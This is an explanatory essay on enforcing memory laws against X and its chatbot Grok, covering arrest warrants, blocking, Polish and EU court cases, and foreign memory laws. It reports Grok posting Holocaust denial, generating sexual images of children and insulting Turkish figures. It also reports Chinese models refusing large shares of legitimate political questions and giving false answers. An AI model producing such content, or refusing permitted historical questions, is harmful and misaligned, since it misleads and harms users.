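A warrant can restrict a suspect's travel for years, but how widely it can be enforced depends on the offence. A European arrest warrant requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 12 months, which denial just meets. The country that catches the suspect may still check whether the conduct is a crime under its own law, because racist offences are exempt from that check only if the maximum sentence is at least three years. Germany might therefore surrender someone whom Spain would not. Interpol, the international police organisation, normally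 requires a maximum sentence of at least two years to circulate an arrest request, so denial alone would not qualify.

Whether a state can get a suspect handed over from abroad can depend on the wording of the warrant and the law where the suspect is arrested, as the cases of two Holocaust deniers show. In October 2008 British police arrested Fredrick Töben, the Australian website owner, at Heathrow airport on a German warrant, but a London court released him because the warrant described the offence too vaguely. Police arrested Vincent Reynouard in Scotland in 2022 on a French warrant, and a court approved his return in 2023. Scotland has no law against Holocaust denial, but the court found that his videos were "grossly offensive" and would have broken British communications law. He was back in France by February 2024.

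### Why the Durov case is different

France's clearest success in pressuring a platform's owner was the arrest of Telegram's Pavel Durov in August 2024. According to Noude, Telegram had been ignoring official requests from French investigators. Judges released Durov after four days on conditions that included €5 million in bail and a ban on leaving France. A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give authorities suspects' IP addresses and phone numbers in response to valid legal requests. Durov said that little had changed in practice, but the timing suggests that the arrest had some effect.

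Uren doubts that Musk would ever have been arrested as Durov was. Durov is a French citizen, while Musk has the support of the American government. Uren also argues that criminal markets flourished on Telegram, whereas X enforces its rules, though imperfectly. Investigators could make a clear demand of Telegram, that it answer requests for data, but it is harder to say what X would have to do to prove that Grok will never deny the Holocaust again.

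Brussels Signal reports that in April 2026 Durov accused France of using criminal investigations to suppress free speech and privacy, and said he was proud to stand alongside Musk. His case may discourage other executives from visiting France, which would make the method less useful in future.

### App stores, payments and blocking

A state can put pressure on the companies that connect a service with its users. In November 2021 the French government ordered search engines and app stores to stop listing Wish, an American shopping site, because it sold dangerous products. Google and Apple complied, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the power in 2022. That power comes from consumer law and does not cover speech. Article 6-3 of the 2004 digital law might work for speech, since its wording could include app stores and perhaps payment companies. But removing X from an app store would not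 stop people from using its website or an app they had already installed.

French courts have more experience with ordering internet providers to block sites. In 2005, associations asked a Paris judge to act against AAARGH, a website that published Holocaust denial through American hosts. The judge first ordered the hosts to act, then ordered French internet providers to block the site. The Cour de cassation upheld the blocking order in 2008, but readers could still find AAARGH at other addresses.

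That method works much better against a website devoted to denial than against X. An internet provider can see that a customer is visiting X, but because the connection is encrypted, it can't see which post the customer is reading. It would therefore have to block all of X to hide the Auschwitz post. Blocking Grok's own site would leave the post visible on X.

The Conseil d'État has also shown that it will review broad blocks strictly. During riots in New Caledonia in May 2024, the government blocked TikTok there for about two weeks. In April 2025 the court ruled the block unlawful because the government had imposed a total block for an indefinite period without looking for less severe measures.

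The Digital Services Act allows a temporary block only as a last resort. The breach must continue despite other measures, cause serious harm, and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. For X, the Irish regulator would have to ask an Irish court, which could normally block the service for four weeks at a time. Holocaust denial alone would rarely meet that test, though the sexual images of children that Grok generated might.

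Indonesia and Malaysia moved much faster. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, both because of sexual deepfakes. The Malaysian regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and found that their answers relied too much on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised safeguards. (Turkey had blocked particular Grok posts in 2025.)

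The blocks were short and each had a clear condition for ending. But they probably weren't the only reason for the new safeguards, since X was facing investigations in Britain, the EU and California at the same time. People could also evade the blocks with software that hid their location. The American government now promotes such access itself. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the government launched freedom.gov in February 2026, reportedly as a portal to content banned in Europe.

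| Tool | Legal basis in France | Main cost or limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of a local office | Criminal procedure; denial alone is not serious enough for a forced search | The company may leave | X's Paris offices searched; results not public |
| Fines on local assets | Criminal law, or a civil daily penalty | Reaches only the liable company's property | Brazil made X pay; Clearview resisted France |
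| Trial in absence | Criminal procedure | Possible retrial; a prison sentence has no effect while the person stays away | Italian convictions of Google managers overturned |
| Arrest warrant | Criminal procedure and EU surrender rules | Diplomatic conflict; depends on travel | Reynouard returned to France; Töben released |
| App-store removal | Consumer law; possibly Article 6-3 | Does not remove installed apps | Worked against Wish |
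| Blocking | Article 6-3; the Digital Services Act as a last resort | Cuts off lawful speech; users can evade it | X complied in Brazil; AAARGH moved to other addresses |

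## What happens when states disagree about what may be said of the past?

If France can apply its denial offence to Grok because people in France read the answer, Turkey can apply its law on Atatürk, and Russia its law on the Second World War, on the same ground. The rules on jurisdiction don't rank one country's history above another's. But other countries don't automatically have to help a state apply its law to foreigners, and their courts can refuse to do so to protect free expression. Germany's highest civil court refused on that ground in 2018, when a Polish survivor of Auschwitz asked it to enforce a Polish judgment.

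### Poland's law on blaming the nation

Foreign journalists and politicians have often called the Nazi camps in occupied Poland "Polish death camps". Most of them mean the location, but the phrase suggests that Poles ran the camps, which Germany built and operated.

On 26 January 2018 the lower house of the Polish parliament passed a law against falsely blaming Poland for Nazi crimes. Under the new Article 55a, as translated in gov.pl's *Nowelizacja ustawy o IPN* (2018), anyone who "publicly and contrary to the facts" attributed responsibility or co-responsibility for Nazi crimes to the Polish nation or state risked up to three years in prison. Article 55b applied this to foreigners regardless of the law where they acted. French law requires some connection with France, but the Polish offence didn't require even a reader in Poland, so a columnist writing in Sydney for Australians could have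 committed it.

The Polish law would also have suited a case against a chatbot company better than the French offence does. It made even unintentional statements punishable by a fine or restriction of liberty, and it added the offence to the list of offences for which companies can be liable.

The Polish law's main weakness was the phrase "contrary to the facts". *The Polish 'Holocaust Law' revisited* (Bucholc and Komornik, 2019) objects that responsibility is a judgement about facts, not a fact itself. In 1941, Polish residents of Jedwabne murdered their Jewish neighbours. Whether that makes the nation co-responsible for anything is a matter of opinion, which a court can't settle by checking the evidence. The law exempted art and scholarship, but not journalism or survivors' memories. Amnesty International's *The Law on the Institute of National Remembrance* (2018) objects that the law contravened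 freedom of expression.

The Polish League Against Defamation, a private group, made the first complaint the day after the law took effect in March. It objected to a photograph on the website of the Argentine newspaper *Página/12*, according to DW's *Argentine paper sued under Polish Holocaust law* (2018). The media reported no prosecutions. On 27 June, after protests from Israel and pressure from the United States, both houses of parliament voted to repeal the two articles and the president signed the repeal. Article 55a ceased to have effect on 17 July, after four and a half months, according to Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Amendments to the Act on the Institute of National Remembrance* (2019). Bucholc and Komornik cite University of Warsaw research finding that the phrase "Polish death camps" became nine times as frequent online after the law appeared.

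The civil provisions remained, and they let Polish organisations sue over the nation's reputation "irrespective of the governing law". The League's president sued London's *Jewish News* in Warsaw over an article about property taken from Jews, and lost in May 2019. Tobitt (2019), in *Jewish News wins legal case*, reports that the newspaper called it one of the first civil cases under the new law. The court awarded the paper some costs, but the paper had spent 18 months defending the case in Warsaw.

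### Which court can hear a claim about a nation's honour?

Polish law protects a person's national identity and dignity, and Polish courts have let people sue over phrases such as "Polish death camps" even when the text didn't mention them. EU rules on jurisdiction limit which of these claims Polish courts can hear.

In April 2017 a regional newspaper in Regensburg, Germany, called Treblinka a "Polish extermination camp" in an article on its website about a Holocaust survivor. The publisher corrected the phrase within hours, after an email from the Polish consulate in Munich. A former Auschwitz prisoner living in Warsaw sued there anyway. The publisher replied that it wrote regional news in German and could not have expected a trial in Poland.

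In *Mittelbayerischer Verlag KG v SM* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely sided with the publisher. It held that a claimant can sue at home for all the damage from an online text only if the text makes it possible to identify him as an individual. Belonging to a "vast identifiable group", such as a nation, isn't enough, because the group's members may live anywhere in the Union and the publisher could be sued in every member state.

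In February 2025 the Polish Supreme Court held that Polish courts might still have jurisdiction over the damage the man suffered in Poland. Wasielewicz (2026) writes in *All or nothing?* that this could allow compensation, but that a court with jurisdiction over only part of the damage can't order an online text corrected or removed, because such an order has effects everywhere.

On 18 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave associations more scope to sue. A veterans' association and a former soldier of the Home Army, Poland's wartime resistance, had sued the German companies ZDF and UFA Fiction (Grzesiok-Horosz, 2026, *jurisdiction over infringements of personality rights*). They said a television series showed the Home Army as antisemitic and complicit in the Holocaust. The court's *The Court of Justice provides guidance on the rules of jurisdiction* (2026) explains that,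 for the online version, the soldier can't sue in Poland for all the damage because viewers couldn't identify him. The association can, if the series clearly identifies the Home Army, because the association exists mainly to defend the unit's memory.

If Grok repeated the Bataclan rumour and clearly identified the victims as a group, an association devoted mainly to their memory might be able to sue X's Irish company in France for all the damage, even though a bereaved family could not. But French law has no equivalent of the Polish right to an undistorted national history, so the claim might still fail.

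Marola (2026), in *The CJEU Rules in Idziski*, points out that associations in several member states could all exist to defend the same group, and each could then sue in its own country. The court had cited the same risk of multiplying the possible courts as a reason to turn individuals away.

### Why Germany refused to enforce a Polish judgment

In July 2013 the German broadcaster ZDF announced a documentary on its website and, through a careless translation from French, referred to "the Polish extermination camps Majdanek and Auschwitz". The Polish embassy complained four days later, and ZDF corrected the text the same day. ZDF then wrote two letters of apology to Karol Tendera, a Polish survivor of Auschwitz, and later published a general apology.

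Tendera sued in Kraków, where the appeal court ordered ZDF in December 2016 to publish an apology on its home page for a month, in bold 14-point type inside a frame. ZDF had to express regret for a phrase "falsifying" the history of the Polish people and apologise for violating Tendera's national dignity. ZDF published the apology on its website, but Tendera considered it inadequately published and asked the German courts to enforce the judgment.

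Two German courts agreed to enforce the Polish order, but the BGH, Germany's highest civil court, overruled them on 19 July 2018. EU law lets a court refuse to enforce a judgment from another member state if it manifestly conflicts with the public policy of the court's own country. *Deutsche Vernichtungslager in Polen* (2018) rests on narrower grounds than the outcome suggests. The court said that free speech does not protect the claim that Poles ran the camps, because it is a false statement of fact. But the court considered it a matter of opinion whether ZDF had falsified Polish history and injured Tendera's national dignity, and the German constitution forbids forcing anyone to publish another person's opinion as their own. The court also thought the order excessive after ZDF's prompt correction and apologies.

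The BGH therefore rejected the prescribed apology without rejecting the historical truth behind it. A Polish order that required only an accurate correction would have had a better chance of being enforced. Similarly, if Grok made a false statement about Auschwitz, German courts might enforce a foreign judgment ordering X to correct it, but refuse to enforce one that required X to confess in the court's words that it had insulted a nation.

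Tendera died the year after the ruling. His son took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights (Notes from Poland, *Son of Auschwitz survivor takes Germany to human rights court*, 2021). Wasielewicz wrote in early 2026 that the court had not yet decided the case.

### Memory laws in five other states

| State | What the law punishes | Maximum prison term | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Denying facts established at Nuremberg; knowingly false claims about Soviet conduct in the Second World War | Five years if online | Covers foreigners abroad if the offence is against Russia's interests |
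| Turkey | Publicly insulting the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder | Three years, or more if through the press | Can cover foreigners who later enter Turkey; courts can block foreign content |
| China | Insulting or slandering "heroes and martyrs", in serious cases | Three years | The code's general rule on foreigners' offences abroad covers only graver crimes |
| South Korea | Spreading falsehoods about the Gwangju uprising of May 1980, which the army crushed | Five years | Generally not if the act is lawful where it takes place |
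| Rwanda | Denying, minimising or justifying the 1994 genocide | Seven years | Used against a foreigner over writings published abroad |

These laws differ in what they treat as false. The Korean law targets claims such as the one that North Korean troops were behind the uprising, and it exempts scholarship, art and news reporting. In Russia, a court fined a car mechanic, Vladimir Luzgin, 200,000 roubles in 2016 for sharing a text that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September, so a chatbot that gave the standard account of 1939 might break Russian law.

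Such laws can affect people who publish in other countries. In 2010 Rwandan police arrested Peter Erlinder, an American lawyer who had defended a suspect before the UN tribunal for Rwanda, while he was in Kigali. They arrested him for genocide denial, largely because of what he had written abroad. The authorities released him on bail after about three weeks.

### Turkey's order against Grok

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's content on X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities accused Grok of insulting President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. It describes the block as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool. The order covered about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

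Turkish law made such an order simple. Turkey's 2007 internet law lists insulting Atatürk among the grounds for blocking content, and a court can block a single post, as OSW's *Discipline and punish* explains. The court did not have to decide who at xAI had intended the insult, a question that is the main obstacle to the French denial charge.

The authorities found it harder to act against Grok as a whole. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that an earlier order to ban Grok had no effect. A further order became public in September and covered Grok's entire X account, on grounds of national security and public order. Grok was still accessible in Turkey when bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reported this further order. Even if internet providers had applied it, people could have kept using Grok through its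 tab in X.

The case isn't a close match for the Auschwitz post, because Grok had produced profane insults, not a false account of an event, and two of the three subjects had nothing to do with memory law. But Turkey's claim to jurisdiction is as good as France's, because people in Turkey could read the posts, which concerned Turkish figures, on a service that operates there.

### When no answer is safe everywhere

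Some questions have no answer that is legally safe in every country. Cyprus has punished denial of the Armenian genocide since 2015. In Turkey, prosecutors have used the offence of insulting the Turkish nation against people who said it happened. A court convicted the journalist Hrant Dink in 2005 over articles on Armenian identity, and a nationalist murdered him in 2007. A chatbot asked whether the killings of Armenians were genocide therefore risks legal trouble in one of the two countries whether it answers yes or no.

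Poland and Ukraine may be moving towards a similar conflict over the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), whose fighters massacred Polish civilians in Volhynia in 1943. A 2015 Ukrainian law honours the UPA's members as fighters for independence and declares it unlawful to deny the legitimacy of their struggle. On 3 July 2026 the Polish parliament held a first reading of the president's bill to penalise promoting the ideology of the UPA and the OUN-B, the political movement behind it, according to Gazeta.pl's *W Sejmie o UPA. Bogucki*. Ukraine's foreign ministry warned Poland against "one-sided" escalation, as Радіо Свобода's *У МЗС «уважно стежать» за обговоренням у польському Сеймі* reports. A careful chatbot could describe both the massacres and the fight for independence, but a short reply on X has little room for both.

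### Models that carry their home country's rules

A memory law can also affect readers abroad without any court order, because a developer may train a model to follow its home country's rules and then export it. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep at least 500 test questions that a model is supposed to refuse, and ensure that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them.

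In January 2025 the American software-testing company Promptfoo measured the effect by testing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 1,360 English prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China, including the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The model refused to answer about 85 per cent of them. Promptfoo designed the prompts to be provocative, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer refusals.

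In a broader comparison published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in Chinese and in English, and repeated each question 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. The Chinese models were more restrictive than the American ones even in English, which suggests that censored Chinese training text doesn't fully explain the gap. Some answers were false, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Several of the models were old when the study appeared, so the figures may not describe current ones.

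A chatbot's willingness to criticize a government can also depend on the language of the request. In early 2025, a developer known as xlr8harder gave models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 complied with most in English but only about half in Chinese. The American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet also complied less often in Chinese.

Models built outside China are biased too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues asked models from several regions to describe thousands of political figures. The models' judgements varied with their region of origin and the language of the question. But describing a politician more or less favourably is a much milder bias than refusing to discuss a massacre.

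A chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen would not break any French memory law, because refusing to discuss an event is different from denying it. But the refusal can hide more of the past from a reader in Lyon than one false post that historians immediately correct. Downloaded models offer a partial remedy because others can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects like Tiananmen.

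### The argument from reciprocity

Critics of the French claim argue that a country which wants its memory law obeyed abroad must accept everyone else's. The argument has five steps:

1. A state may apply its speech law to a foreign chatbot's answer that is aimed at people on its territory.
2. This power depends on where the readers are, not on whether the law is wise or the answer false.
3. States are legally equal, so every state has the same power.
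4. Some states punish true statements and reasonable opinions about their past.
5. Anyone who helps to enforce one such law must therefore help to enforce them all.

If all five hold, making Grok obey French law on Auschwitz means making it obey Russian law on 1939.

The first three claims are sound as general statements about jurisdiction, although EU law complicates France's power over companies based in other member states. Luzgin's conviction supports the fourth. The fifth is legally wrong, because one country's power to make a rule doesn't oblige any other country to enforce it. Germany's BGH refused to enforce a judgment from another EU member, even though EU members have an unusually strong duty to cooperate, so Germany could refuse a Russian judgment far more easily.

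The argument is stronger as a warning about politics. One country can copy another's law. Supporters of the Polish law compared it with bans on Holocaust denial, and the law article *The critical analysis of Art. 55a of the Act* classes talk of "Polish death camps" as a "soft" form of the Auschwitz lie. But governments don't need a French precedent to pass such laws, since Turkey's law on Atatürk dates from 1951, almost forty years before France's Gayssot Act.

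It also has force for companies. To protect its staff and customers in Istanbul, a business may comply with a Turkish order, whatever a German judge would think of it. If X hides a post in France because French law requires it, X can no longer tell the Turkish government that it doesn't obey foreign speech laws. It has to explain why it treats French and Turkish law differently.

### Do the replies work?

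France can argue that its denial offence protects the findings of courts, while the Polish law punished opinions about a nation. This difference is real, and it is the best reason to treat the Auschwitz post separately. But Russia and South Korea can also cite court judgments. Russia's law starts with the Nuremberg judgment, then adds claims about Soviet conduct that the tribunal never examined. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of former president Chun Doo-hwan in 1997 for his part in the Gwangju killings, but France would not count a Korean judgment. If rulings by any national court counted, a government that controlled its judges could use them to establish its preferred version of history.

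**Human rights review.** A state's memory law deserves more respect if an independent court can strike it down or limit its use. The European Court of Human Rights has limited how several countries use such laws. It found against Switzerland in the Perinçek case and ruled in 2010 that Turkey had violated Dink's freedom of expression. But Russia has been outside the European Convention since September 2022, and the Court has no authority over China, South Korea or Rwanda.

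The UN Human Rights Committee's criticism of memory laws applies to more countries. Russia, South Korea and Rwanda have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights; China has signed but never ratified it. In General Comment 34 (2011), the Committee rejects any "general prohibition of expressions of an erroneous opinion" about past events. A state may still restrict speech where necessary to protect other people's rights or public order, and it must prohibit advocacy of racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement.

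Much of what Russia and Turkey do would violate this standard, but it is also awkward for France, whose courts presume that Holocaust denial incites hatred. France can cite the decision in which the Committee accepted Faurisson's conviction because his statements tended to strengthen antisemitism. The Committee's general comments carry authority but don't bind states, so neither text settles the matter. X could not consistently cite the Committee's position against Turkey and ignore it when France makes a demand.

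If each state controls only what people on its own territory read, no government can impose its history on everyone else. Russian law, for example, would not decide what people in Paris learn about 1939. Geo-blocking makes this limit possible for posts. But the limit does not help readers in Russia, who may need a foreign source most.

The reply also works less well for chatbots than for posts. Retraining a shared model for one government can affect users everywhere, as the Chinese models' refusals in English show. If a company restricts answers in only one country, users there may not realize that anything is missing, because a chatbot can leave out a massacre and still give a fluent answer that looks complete. When X withholds a post because of a legal demand, it shows a notice. Chatbot companies could likewise tell users that local law has restricted an answer, unless that law also forbids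 the notice.
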